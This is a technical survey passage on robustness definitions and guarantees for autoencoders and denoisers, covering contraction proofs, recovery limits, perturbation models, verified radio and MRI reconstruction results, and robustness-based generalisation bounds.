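A map whose L2 Lipschitz constant L is below 1 satisfies contraction in L2 at every input, with δ = Lε. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (Shukla and Nair, 2026) designs image denoisers to have this property, partly because some restoration algorithms apply a denoiser repeatedly and provably converge if it is contractive. Each of the network's 30 layers blends its input with the noisy image, reduces fine detail and applies a convolution, scaled so that the layer as a whole brings any two inputs closer together.

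Shukla and Nair report that their denoiser produces much better images than earlier denoisers with such guarantees, though not as good as those from the best unconstrained networks. However, their proof treats the noisy image in the blending step as fixed. If that image is also the network's input, a disturbance changes both the input and the blending step, and the proof does not bound the combined effect.

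Even a valid proof that an autoencoder is contractive would not show that it separates noise from the image. A map that halves every pixel value is contractive, but it shrinks the image and the noise by the same factor.

### The sine-curve proof

Böing used contraction to prove that a trained autoencoder denoises. The training data were noisy copies of a sine curve sampled at 30 time steps, so the clean signal x* was known exactly. For δ = 0.1, the robustness radius at x* was 0.288 in L∞. He concluded that the autoencoder maps every input within 0.288 of the sine curve to an output within 0.1 of it.

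The conclusion differs slightly from what the solver proved. Both the definition and the solver's formula limit how far the outputs can be from f(x*), the network's reconstruction of the sine curve, rather than from the curve itself. By the triangle inequality, the outputs are within 0.1 + e* of the curve, where e* is the reconstruction error on the curve. The network provably reduces the largest disturbances as long as e* is below 0.188. Replacing f(x*) with x* in the solver's formula would test the stated conclusion directly, and the formula would be no larger because both are lists of known constants.

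Böing adds that the proof does not establish denoising within the target area. An input 0.01 from the curve could produce an output 0.1 away. Further proofs with smaller values could narrow this gap. A proof that inputs within 0.1 of the curve give outputs within 0.04 of it would establish denoising for disturbances between 0.04 and 0.1. No such proof can give an output bound below e*, because every ball around the clean curve includes the curve itself, whose output is e* away.

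The example is also unusually easy because it has only one clean signal. A constant map that returned the sine curve would remove all the noise and pass with e* = 0. The proof therefore cannot show that the autoencoder preserves differences between clean signals, which is the harder part of denoising.

Training with more noise gave a larger radius on average, which makes such a proof more likely to succeed, but the proof is still needed. The ten networks trained at each noise level varied widely, and Böing attributes this to training, since the property itself involves no randomness.

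### Real datasets

Böing could not prove denoising on any of the five real datasets he tried, because every radius was below the tolerance of 0.1. Penalising differences between neighbouring affine pieces gave the largest radii. He suggests that a stronger penalty would produce networks that provably denoise, but might make their codes less useful for classification.

These results do not show that the networks failed to remove noise. If the clean signals form a continuous family that extends more than 0.1 from x*, an autoencoder that copies them all exactly has a radius of at most 0.1. It would fail this test however well it removed other disturbances. In that case, a stronger penalty could help the network pass only by making it copy clean signals less accurately. The reference inputs were class averages, which may also not be clean signals, since averaging can blur features that occur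 at different times.

The result can also depend on the tolerance δ, so a failure at one value does not rule out contraction at another. At (0.2, 0), the toy memoriser has a radius of 0.05 for δ = 0.1, so it fails. For δ = 0.5, its radius is 0.55, so it passes.

### Uniform recovery

Uniform recovery avoids both problems with contraction. It compares the output with the clean signal, which rules out the constant map and the memoriser in the toy problem. It covers only the admissible perturbations, so the projection satisfies it. Those perturbations limit how small δ can be, because no map can recover two different clean signals from the same input.

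The condition that δ be smaller than the largest perturbation is weak when perturbations are large. The memoriser passes with δ = 0.25 if vertical disturbances can reach 0.5, and even the constant map passes with δ = 1 if they can reach 2. The identity never passes, however large the disturbances are. A claim of uniform recovery is therefore informative only if it gives the value of δ, and δ is worth comparing with the differences between clean signals as well as with the noise.

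If the map is continuous and the sets of clean signals and perturbations are closed and bounded, improvement implies uniform recovery, because the largest recovery error occurs at some x and v, and improvement makes that error smaller than ‖v‖. Contraction at every clean signal also implies uniform recovery over the same ball if δ plus the largest reconstruction error on clean signals is less than ε.

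### Published properties of the same form

Uniform recovery, as worded here, combines several published properties and is not a standard definition. Le and colleagues verify the closest of these properties for their radio system. It requires the decoder's output to stay within τ of a given clean image for every received code in a box. The disturbance affects the code, but the error is measured on the image, so requiring τ to be smaller than the disturbance would not be meaningful.

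Their training method uses the same triangle inequality as the sine-curve example. If the received code is within r of the transmitted code in L2 and the decoder has Lipschitz constant L, the root-mean-square error over n pixel values is at most the error without disturbance plus Lr/√n. Training to reduce Lr/√n lowered the computed bound on L for their largest decoder from 215.6 to 25.5. The certified mean absolute error fell from above 1 to 0.08. A value above 1 is useless because pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

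The certified errors that Xu and colleagues computed for variational autoencoders also have this form, but include a probability. Pal and Johnson base the permitted output range on what the device receiving the signal can accept, such as a range of voltages. This is often a better way to choose δ than comparing it with the noise.

Other properties measure the distance to the nearest clean signal, which may not be the original. Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, study the denoisers inside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. They call a denoiser an approximate projection if, for some η below 1,

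‖f(y) − p(y)‖ ≤ η‖y − p(y)‖

where p(y) is the clean signal nearest to y in L2. The condition applies to every y that has a unique nearest clean signal, provided that the noise level given to the denoiser roughly matches the distance to that signal.

If the clean signals form a smooth surface, then by a classical result p(x + v) = x whenever v is perpendicular to the surface at x and shorter than the surface's reach. For such disturbances, an approximate projection has a recovery error of at most η‖v‖, so it satisfies both improvement and uniform recovery. If v is longer than the reach, the nearest signal may not be x. On the unit circle, which has a reach of 1, moving (1, 0) inwards by 0.9 gives (0.1, 0), whose nearest point is still (1, 0), but moving it by 1.1 gives (−0.1, 0), whose nearest point is (−1, 0).

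Random noise also has a small component along the surface. Permenter and Yuan show that if random noise v is small compared with the reach, then with high probability the distance from p(x + v) to x is at most a constant times √(d/n) times the length of v. Here d is the dimension of the surface and n is the dimension of the input. For a ten-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixels, √(d/n) is 0.11. The bound can fail against an attacker, who can direct the whole disturbance along the surface.

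Their analysis of very large noise confirms that a relative bound can require very little. Most diffusion models start with noise 50 to 100 times as large as the diameter of the training set. At 50 times the diameter, a denoiser that always returns the average training image can satisfy the condition with η = 0.02, because the distance from any clean image to the average is small compared with the noise.

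*Denoising as Projection* (2026) proves a bound that holds for every input in a neighbourhood of the clean surface. For a small enough noise parameter σ, the estimate is within Cσ|log σ| of the nearest clean point, where the constant C does not depend on the input or on σ. The bound approaches zero as σ does, but it is useful at a given noise level only if C is known and small enough.

*Spectral Stability and Convergence of the Unnormalized Graph Laplacian* (2026) analyses a different kind of denoiser, which estimates the clean surface from additional noisy data. For a dataset of N points, it bounds the largest distance between a denoised point and its clean counterpart. If each point's distance exceeds the bound with probability at most 1/N^(p+1), the probability that any of them does is at most 1/N^p. This guarantee covers N random disturbances, whereas uniform recovery covers every admissible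 disturbance.

An older definition concerns recovery of the code. *Provable Bounds for Learning Some Deep Representations* (2013) calls an autoencoder denoising if, with high probability over a random code h and random noise η,

E(D(h) + η) = h

Applying the decoder to both sides gives f(D(h) + η) = D(h), so the network recovers the decoded signal exactly. The paper proves this for certain random networks with sparse codes. But the definition treats the decoder's outputs as the clean signals, and a decoder may produce only a few of the signals a user cares about. The memoriser satisfies the definition for any noise below 0.25, because its decoder produces only the five training points.

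### From one signal to a whole clean set

Uniform recovery applies to every clean signal, but each verification experiment above concerns only one. In the toy problem, a solver can treat the position t and the disturbance s as variables, with t between −1 and 1 and s between −0.1 and 0.1. These conditions are all linear, so one proof covers the whole clean set.

Real sets of clean signals seldom have such a description, but proofs at selected reference signals can cover the signals between them. Suppose every clean signal is within ρ of a reference signal, and a verifier enlarges the input region around each reference by ρ. If the verifier proves that all outputs from the enlarged region are within δ of the reference, the recovery error is at most δ + ρ for every clean signal within ρ of that reference.

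For the toy projection, 50 evenly spaced references put every clean signal within ρ = 0.02 of one of them. With δ = 0.02, the proofs succeed and guarantee a recovery error of at most 0.04, which is below the largest disturbance of 0.1. The same spacing in a ten-dimensional clean set would require 50¹⁰ references, or about 10¹⁷. For complex data, a proof for the whole clean set therefore needs either a formula for the set or a way to cover it with far fewer references.

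### Applying the autoencoder twice

A clean signal needs no further cleaning, so one might require a second application of the autoencoder to change nothing:

f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x

A map is idempotent if it reproduces its own outputs exactly, whether or not those outputs are clean. All four toy maps are idempotent, including the identity, which never changes its input.

One could also require the map to copy every clean signal and output only clean signals. This rules out the identity, the constant map and the memoriser, but it does not guarantee noise removal. For example, the map that sends (a, b) to (a + 10b, 0), with the first coordinate cut off at −1 and 1, copies the clean segment exactly and outputs only points in it, so it is idempotent. But it sends (0, 0.1) to (1, 0), which turns a disturbance of 0.1 into an error of 1.

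Uniform recovery implies that f is approximately idempotent when the difference between f(x + v) and x is itself an admissible perturbation. Applying f again then gives an output that is also within δ of x, so the two outputs differ by at most 2δ.

The denoiser with the lowest average error need not be even approximately idempotent. In the earlier Gaussian example, the best map is y/2, so applying it repeatedly to 3 gives 1.5, then 0.75, and eventually approaches zero. Milanfar and Delbracio describe repeated denoising as moving towards a stationary point of an energy function. That point may be far from the original signal. For clean values of −1 and 1, applying the map tanh(4y) repeatedly to 0.1 gives 0.38, 0.91 and 0.999, so the error grows with each application if the clean value was −1.

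## Why the admissible perturbations must be specified

Whether any map can achieve uniform recovery depends on the admissible perturbations, because two different clean signals may lead to the same input.

### The limit on recovery

Suppose that perturbations v and v′ turn two clean signals, x and x′, into the same input:

y = x + v = x′ + v′

The autoencoder receives only y and gives a single output, f(y). By the triangle inequality,

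‖f(y) − x‖ + ‖f(y) − x′‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖

so for at least one of the two signals the recovery error is half of ‖x − x′‖ or more. The proof assumes nothing about f, so neither a larger network nor more training data can get round the limit. Randomness does not help either. The inequality holds for every draw of a variational autoencoder's output, so the average errors for the two signals also add up to at least ‖x − x′‖.

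Suppose the admissible perturbations in the toy problem are all those of L∞ size up to ε, with ε at most 1. The clean signals (−ε, 0) and (ε, 0) can then both become (0, 0). They are 2ε apart, so any map's output for (0, 0) is at least ε from one of them, and no map can recover every clean signal to within a δ smaller than ε. The identity and the projection both achieve an error of ε, so removing noise is no better by this measure than leaving the input unchanged.

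The same is true of any connected set of clean signals that contains two signals at least 2ε apart. Such a set must contain two signals exactly 2ε apart, and their midpoint is within ε of both.

Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of the limit in *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds*. They define the kernel size as the largest distance between two clean signals that can produce the same input. It depends on the measurement process, the clean set and the noise, but not on the reconstruction method. The smallest worst-case recovery error that any map can achieve is between half the kernel size and the full kernel size. The best map returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains every clean signal consistent with the input.

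In L∞, the worst-case error of this map is always half the kernel size, because the centre of a box is at most half its longest side from any point in it. In L2, the error may be larger. If three clean signals, each 1 away from the other two, can all produce the same input, the best output is about 0.58 from each of them, which is more than half the distance between them.

Average error also has a lower limit. Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2025), in *Average Kernel Sizes*, average the distances between clean signals that share an input, and prove that no method's average error over the dataset can be below half that average. An engineer can compute this limit before training anything, given a way to generate the clean signals that could have produced each measurement. Very different methods often end up with similar errors on benchmarks, which motivated this work. If those errors are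 close to the limit, a better network will not reduce them much, and further improvement requires changing the measurements or the dataset.

### Ways around the limit

A definition can avoid the limit by restricting the size of the perturbations, their direction or the clean set. In the toy problem, restricting the size alone is not enough, because the limit equals ε, so reducing ε lowers the limit without removing it.

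Perturbation size does matter when there are gaps between the clean signals. Suppose the clean set contains only the five training points, spaced 0.5 apart. Perturbations smaller than 0.25 cannot turn two of them into the same input, and the memoriser recovers each one exactly. At 0.25 the balls around neighbouring points touch, and the limit jumps from 0 to 0.25.

Restricting the direction of the perturbations makes uniform recovery possible over the whole segment. If they change only the second coordinate, no two clean signals can produce the same corrupted input, and the projection recovers every signal exactly, however large the disturbance. If they also change the first coordinate by up to 0.02, the smallest possible worst-case error is 0.02, which the projection achieves. Uniform recovery is therefore possible for any δ ≥ 0.02, even with vertical disturbances of up to 0.1.

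A map can undo even a disturbance along the segment if the disturbance is always the same. If a faulty sensor always adds exactly 0.1 to the first coordinate, the map can subtract 0.1. If the offset can be anything from 0 to 0.1, the smallest achievable worst-case error is 0.05, which the map attains by subtracting 0.05. The size of a perturbation therefore matters only to the extent that it lets different clean signals produce the same input.

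### Classes of perturbation

The table gives the smallest worst-case recovery error that any map can achieve on the toy clean segment.

| Perturbation | Smallest possible worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Any change of L∞ size up to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Any change to the second coordinate | 0 |
| Masking of the first coordinate | 1 |
| Masking of the second coordinate | 0 |
| Gaussian noise in both coordinates | 1 |
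| Any change to one coordinate, which may be either | 1 |

An error of 1 is no better than the constant map's. The same limit applies under Gaussian noise, even when the noise is weak, because a sufficiently unlikely draw can turn any clean signal into any input. As with random reconstructions, the definition therefore has to allow a failure probability α or exclude the largest draws.

Random noise is also much less harmful than a perturbation of similar size chosen to cause damage. Suppose one output value depends equally on all 784 pixels of an image, and each pixel receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 in the most damaging direction moves the output 28 times as far as the noise typically does. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026), a study of sending images by radio,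 warns that a system can withstand random channel noise and still be vulnerable to deliberate interference. It also treats changes to the image before encoding separately from changes to the transmitted code.

Masking and sensor faults change a few numbers by a large amount, so recovery depends on whether the original values can be inferred from the unchanged numbers. Suppose three sensors measure the same quantity, so every clean signal has the form (t, t, t), and a fault can change one unknown reading to any value. Two different clean signals differ in all three readings, and a single fault in each can remove at most two of those differences, so the two signals can never produce the same corrupted input. The median reading recovers t exactly. With only two sensors, (0, 0) and (1, 1) can both become (0, 1), so the error is at least 0.5 for one of them. An L∞ ball describes such faults poorly,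 because a ball that allows a large error in one reading allows large errors in all of them.

Other perturbations affect the code. Image compression systems based on autoencoders round the numbers in the code before storing them, and rounding to whole numbers changes each by at most 0.5. In *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, Lu, Shi and Ma (2026) explain that training often replaces the rounding with uniform random noise because gradients cannot pass through it.

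When noise affects the code, the limit depends partly on the encoder. In the toy problem, if the code is t and noise changes it by up to 0.1, the recovery error can reach 0.1. If the encoder multiplies the code by 100, the same noise causes an error of at most 0.001. A definition that covers noise in the code therefore has to restrict or penalise the size of the code. Radio systems, for example, limit average transmission power, and compression systems train with a penalty on the number of bits.

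Some changes preserve the meaning of an image but alter most of its pixels. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, mentions spatial changes and changes of colour among the alternatives to norm balls. These changes raise a further difficulty for an autoencoder, because a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel is usually another clean signal, and the network cannot detect the shift. It is therefore more suitable to require that the output shift with the input than that it recover the original position. If T is the shift and f is the autoencoder, f(Tx) should be close to T(f(x)).

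### Contaminated training data

Errors in the training data are a different kind of perturbation, because they change the network that training produces. The robust autoencoder of Zhou and Paffenroth, which Böing included in his comparison of training methods, is designed for this problem. It splits the training data, a matrix X with one example in each row, into a part C that the autoencoder should reproduce and a part S for noise and anomalies. Training minimises

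‖C − f(C)‖₂ + λ‖S‖₁, with C + S = X

where f acts on each row and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in S. Moving part of an example into S costs λ times its size, so this is worthwhile only where the autoencoder would otherwise reproduce the data badly. With a very large λ, S is zero and the method reduces to ordinary training. With λ = 0, S can absorb everything, and C need not resemble the data at all.

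Suppose we add a faulty sixth point, (0, 5), to the five toy training points. With a suitable λ, training moves the 5 into S and fits the network to (0, 0) instead. The fault then does no damage, but the objective gives the same score to every network that copies the five clean points, including the projection and the much steeper ReLU memoriser.

Böing's results are consistent with this analysis. On his five real datasets, the method increased the worst-case error and did not increase the verified robustness radius. He notes that his tests did not measure resistance to noise and anomalies, which is the method's purpose, and concludes that one must define the type of robustness precisely.

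A network can also be stable against input changes but vulnerable to contaminated training data. For example, a network with a constant output has an unlimited robustness radius, because changing the input never changes the output. The best constant output for the six points above is their mean under squared error, with second coordinate 5/6, and their median under absolute error, with second coordinate 0. Moving the faulty point further away moves the mean without limit but leaves the median unchanged.

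A definition of robustness to contaminated training data could require the recovery error on the clean set to be at most δ after training on any dataset that differs from X in at most m rows. This is a property of the training procedure, so a verifier that analyses one trained network cannot prove it.

### Do norm balls match real threats?

Most proofs about autoencoders cover perturbations within norm balls. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that these balls rarely describe what a real attacker can do. They reviewed more than fifty papers on defending classifiers and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random example from the data and may change it by up to ε in some norm.

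Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers had to keep their changes undetectable. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A spammer can design an image from scratch, with no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

Norm balls also match human perception poorly. Moving an image by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is large in any of the usual norms. If a picture has a sharp edge between black and white, the shift changes some pixels by their full range. An L∞ ball of that radius contains every possible picture, so no useful guarantee could cover it. But there are only nine ways to move a picture by at most one whole pixel horizontally and vertically, including not moving it, so running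 the network nine times is enough to check them all.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which was designed for L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they changed background pixels freely and left the digit legible, the defence failed on every image. They also caused errors by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six attempts.

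They add that an attacker may not need to change anything, because a classifier misclassifies some ordinary test images. The same applies to an autoencoder that reconstructs some ordinary inputs badly. ε-δ robustness allows this, but a bound on the worst-case reconstruction error rules it out, because the bound covers every input in the region and is not defined relative to a starting input.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) accepts that norm balls are a very limited model of real threats, but defends them as precise enough for careful work. It argues that a system that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. *RobustBench* similarly calls robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, adds in a note to it that work on small perturbations can be useful basic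 research and may later benefit security.

The argument that this robustness is necessary is weaker for autoencoders, because their disturbances often come from faults and noise rather than attackers. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which defends the study of norm-bounded attackers, acknowledges that they can be both too weak and too strong. They cannot make some changes that real attackers could, but they have full control over every input value. Because of this full control, a denoising network can fail to be robust over the full ball and still remove the real disturbance perfectly, as the toy projection does.

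A norm ball can also describe the admissible perturbations exactly. If each of a machine's sensors is accurate to within 0.1 and their errors are unrelated, the possible readings fill an L∞ box of radius 0.1 around the true values.

### A wireless image decoder

The radio system that Le and colleagues verified shows how much a certificate depends on the description of the disturbance. Each transmitted symbol sᵢ is a complex number, and the receiver obtains

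ŝᵢ = h·sᵢ + nᵢ

Here nᵢ is noise, which differs from symbol to symbol. The factor h rotates every symbol in the transmission by the same small unknown angle, which remains because the receiver corrects imperfectly for the channel. Le and colleagues assume that the receiver corrects the signal's strength exactly.

They limit the noise on each symbol's real and imaginary parts to three standard deviations. For symbols with an average power of 1 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the standard deviation is 0.07, so each part can change by up to 0.21.

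Gaussian noise on one axis stays within three standard deviations 99.7 per cent of the time, but, as Le and colleagues point out, this figure does not apply to all axes jointly. Their largest network uses 256 symbols and therefore 512 axes. If the noise is independent across axes, all 512 values stay within their intervals in 0.9973⁵¹² of transmissions, or about 25 per cent. To cover 99.7 per cent of whole transmissions, the intervals would have to be about half as wide again, at about 4.55 standard deviations, and this would increase the certified error. The certificate does not cover transmissions outside the intervals, although they may still decode well.

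For the rotation, Le and colleagues compared two descriptions. The simpler one gives each symbol its own interval. A rotation of up to 10 degrees moves a symbol of size 1 by at most 2 sin 5°, or 0.17, so the verifier lets the real and imaginary parts of every symbol move by that much independently. This admits many disturbances that no shared rotation could produce. Suppose two symbols both equal 1 and the decoder subtracts one imaginary part from the other. A shared rotation changes both imaginary parts equally, so the difference stays at zero, but independent intervals allow it to reach 0.35.

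The other description treats h as the unknown. Each received symbol depends linearly on the real and imaginary parts of h, so Le and colleagues add a linear layer in front of the decoder that multiplies every symbol by the same h. The verifier then needs only two intervals to describe the rotation. For rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, the real part lies between 0.985 and 1 and the imaginary part between −0.174 and 0.174. Bound propagation handles linear layers exactly, so the extra layer adds no approximation.

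The table gives the median certified bound on the mean absolute pixel error, over all the noise levels and rotation limits tested.

| Network | Separate intervals | Shared rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Large | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The reduction for the large network is 41 per cent. Most of the gain comes from large rotations. On the small network at 20 decibels, raising the rotation limit from 0 to 10 degrees increased the bound from 0.32 to 0.52 with separate intervals, but only to 0.33 with a shared rotation.

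Le and colleagues also tried to prove 350 properties of the large network at 10 degrees, one for each combination of ten images, five noise levels and seven values of the error threshold τ. They certified 19 using separate intervals and 192 using a shared rotation. Both counts are for the network trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. Without that training, they certified none with either description.

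The thresholds in this count were lenient, from 0.25 to 0.40 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A decoder that always returned uniform mid-grey would have an error of 0.25 on an image whose pixel values are spread evenly over that scale. Many of the 192 certificates may therefore allow an unrecognisable picture. The bound of 0.128 in the tests with real radios is more informative.

For those tests, Le and colleagues first measured the link's signal-to-noise ratio, which was 27.4 decibels, and its phase errors. They limited rotation to 5.4 degrees, the 99th percentile of those errors. The certificate holds only while the link stays within these limits, although computing a new one takes less than a second. The certificate also covers deliberate interference within the noise intervals, but a hostile transmitter need not stay within them.

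### Perturbations that a measurement cannot reveal

In medical imaging, part of the disturbance is the absence of data. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners often take fewer measurements than a full image requires, which shortens the scan. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, describe the process with a linear model:

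y = Bx + v

Here x is the image, v is noise, and the matrix B has fewer rows than columns. Some nonzero changes u therefore satisfy Bu = 0, so adding u to the image does not change the measurements. The kernel size is named after the kernel of B, which is the set of all u with Bu = 0. If x and x + u are both possible images, every reconstruction method has an error of at least ‖u‖/2 on one of them, even without noise.

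Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum. The images (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) both give 1, and their L∞ distance is 0.4, so any reconstruction from the sum has an error of at least 0.2 for one of them. Only knowledge of the clean set can reduce this error. For example, if the two pixels of a real image are always equal, the sum determines both. But this kind of assumption may be wrong for a patient with a rare abnormality.

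Details that the measurements barely reveal cause a related problem. Suppose that the measurements of two images differ by only η, and that a method with Lipschitz constant L reconstructs both to within e. Then ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2e + Lη, so

L ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2e)/η

If the images are 1 apart, their measurements are 0.01 apart and e is 0.1, L must be at least 80. Reconstructing such details accurately therefore requires a method that magnifies small changes in the measurements, including changes due to noise.

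Buğday and colleagues searched for noise that would make two standard networks, UNet and E2E-VarNet, add a short white line to the middle of a knee or brain scan. They limited the change in each raw measurement to 10⁻⁶ and kept the rest of the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. The attack almost always succeeded. The limit is larger than it sounds because it is in the scanner's own units. When they converted the measurements into an image without a neural network, the relative change was 1 to 2 per cent. The networks' reconstructions changed by 10 to 76 per cent on average, depending on the network and the type of scan.

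Standard measures of image quality did not reliably identify the reconstructions with false details, partly because a short line covers few pixels and so has little effect on an average over the whole image. A robustness definition for this use would need a distance that gives weight to small, medically important regions.

It is unclear whether older methods without neural networks are safer. Buğday and colleagues cite one study in which both kinds of method were vulnerable to attacks tailored to them, and another in which both were robust. They see more support overall for the older methods being stable, but no consensus. The limit set by the kernel applies to both kinds of method.

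### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) is an international standard on proving robustness mathematically. It treats robustness as inseparable from the network's domain, the set of inputs on which the network is supposed to work. The standard requires that a set of clearly defined attributes determine the domain, and recommends that the robustness specification limit those attributes. For a system that detects faces, the attributes might include the size of the face in pixels, how much of it is visible and the angle of the camera.

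Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs must also state a stability property. This can be posed as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output varies by less than a threshold, or as a search for the largest domain on which the output is stable. For an autoencoder, the first means checking ε-δ robustness and the second means finding the robustness radius.

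ISO/IEC distinguish local properties, which concern inputs near one sample, from global properties, which concern all possible inputs. Local properties are easier to specify, but a proof for one sample does not extend to others. Global properties suit networks whose inputs have a clear meaning, such as aircraft collision-avoidance networks, because engineers can state which input values are realistic.

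The radio certificate fits this scheme well because its attributes, the signal-to-noise ratio and the angle of rotation, both have measured limits. Medical scans are harder to describe. According to the standard, two scans of the same patient are never identical, because the patient's position, the lighting and the random noise all vary. The user has to turn each of these into a bounded attribute.

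The standard also distinguishes stability from sensitivity, the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. Stability is desirable when the change is noise and sensitivity when it is informative, so the user has to decide which changes are which. In the toy problem, a change in the first coordinate from 0.3 to 0.4 could be a measurement error or a different signal, and the right output depends on which it is.

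## What robustness says about generalisation

People usually train an autoencoder on a sample of data and then apply it to inputs outside the sample. An autoencoder generalises if it still works on those inputs, but researchers use the word for several different claims:

- A region guarantee bounds the error at every point of a stated region, whether or not the point was in the training data. A proved worst-case reconstruction error is an example.
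- A small generalisation gap means that the average error on new inputs from the training distribution is close to the average training error.
- Generalisation to a different distribution means that the average error stays low when the inputs come from elsewhere, such as a new type of sensor.

The toy maps show that one of these claims can hold while another fails. In the table, the training distribution is uniform over the clean segment. In the last column, the clean signals have moved up to the line b = 0.5.

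| Map | Average training error | Average error on the segment | Generalisation gap | Largest error on the segment | Average error after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Memoriser | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The constant map has the largest errors on the segment, but its gap is negative because its training points happen to lie further from the origin than the average clean signal. The projection is perfect on the training distribution but fails after the move because it removes the new height as if it were noise.

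### Bounds from a Lipschitz constant

Robustness helps with all three claims if f has a known Lipschitz constant L. Write e(x) = ‖x − f(x)‖ for the reconstruction error. For any inputs x and y, the triangle inequality gives

|e(x) − e(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − y‖

so the error has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L.

It follows that every input within ρ of a training point xᵢ has an error of at most e(xᵢ) + (1 + L)ρ. In the toy problem, every clean signal is within 0.25 of a training point, so a map with L = 1 that copies the five training points exactly has an error of at most 0.5 anywhere on the segment. This argument involves no probability, but it covers only inputs close to the training data.

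For a different distribution, let W be the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance inputs must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. Moving an input changes its error by at most (1 + L) times the distance moved, so the average error rises by at most (1 + L)W. In the table, W is 0.5, so the bound for the projection is a rise of 1, while the actual rise is 0.5. Using the bound requires an upper limit on W, which a user with no data from the new distribution can only assume.

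Useful guarantees far from the training data require an assumption about how the data continue there. Cosentino, Balestriero and Aazhang (2020), in *Deep Autoencoders*, assume that continuous transformations, such as rotations, generate the whole dataset from one signal. If θ is the amount of transformation and s is a small change in it, then

x(θ + s) ≈ (I + sG)x(θ)

where the matrix G describes the transformation. Training can estimate G from pairs of neighbouring data points. Cosentino and colleagues add penalties that make the network's affine pieces follow these transformations, including in places without data, and prove that the resulting autoencoder generalises if the assumption is true. For points on a circle, G generates rotations, so a short arc could in principle determine the rest of the circle. A Lipschitz constant alone would give a bound that grows with the distance from the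 arc.

### The cell-counting bound

The generalisation gap requires a statistical argument, because the training sample may not represent the distribution. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) divide the data space into K cells before seeing the data. They call a learning algorithm robust if the error at a training point differs by at most a stated amount from the error at any other point in the same cell. For an autoencoder, that amount is at most (1 + L)d when the cells have diameter d.

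Suppose that the N training inputs are independent draws from the distribution and that no error exceeds B. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the size of the generalisation gap is at most

(1 + L)d + B√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/α))/N)

The first term covers differences within cells. If each cell contained exactly its expected share of the training inputs, the gap could not exceed this term.

The second term covers the mismatch between the expected and actual shares. Let p_k be the probability of cell k and N_k the number of training inputs in it. Xu and Mannor use the inequality

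P(Σ_k |N_k/N − p_k| ≥ t) ≤ 2^K · exp(−Nt²/2)

The factor 2^K appears because the total mismatch is twice the largest excess in any group of cells, and K cells form 2^K groups. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t gives the square root in the bound.

For example, suppose the inputs lie in the unit square with L∞ distance, which is cut into 100 cells of side 0.1. With L = 1, B = 1, N = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the first term is 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 and the second is √((138.6 + 6.0)/10,000) = 0.12. With 95 per cent confidence, the average error on new inputs is therefore within 0.32 of the average training error. Smaller cells reduce the first term and increase the second. The best square grid has 169 cells and gives a bound of 0.31.

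The same paper contains a version for quantiles, which is closer to a worst-case guarantee. In this example, it shows that at least 87 per cent of new inputs have an error at most 0.20 above the largest training error. It gives no limit for the rest, which would include the worst failures.

Denoising weakens the bound because the recovery error depends on both the clean signal and the noisy input, so the cells have to divide the space of pairs. If both lie in the unit square, dividing this space into cells of side 0.1 takes 10,000 cells instead of 100, and the second term rises from 0.12 to 1.18. The bound is then vacuous, because no error in this example exceeds 1.

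### High-dimensional data

The same thing happens to plain reconstruction in higher dimensions. A 30-dimensional cube contains 10³⁰ cells of side 0.1, which makes the second term about 10¹³ for 10,000 samples. Larger cells do not make the bound useful, because the first term falls below 1 only if every axis is divided into at least three intervals, which gives at least 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, cells. Bringing the sum of the two terms down to 1 would then take about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ samples.

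Real data occupy few of these cells, and Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, exploit this. If T is the number of cells that contain at least one training input, they replace the second term with

B[(√2 + 1)√(T ln(2K/α)/N) + 2T ln(2K/α)/N]

where B now only has to bound the errors of the trained network. The total number of cells appears only inside a logarithm, and T can be counted from the training data.

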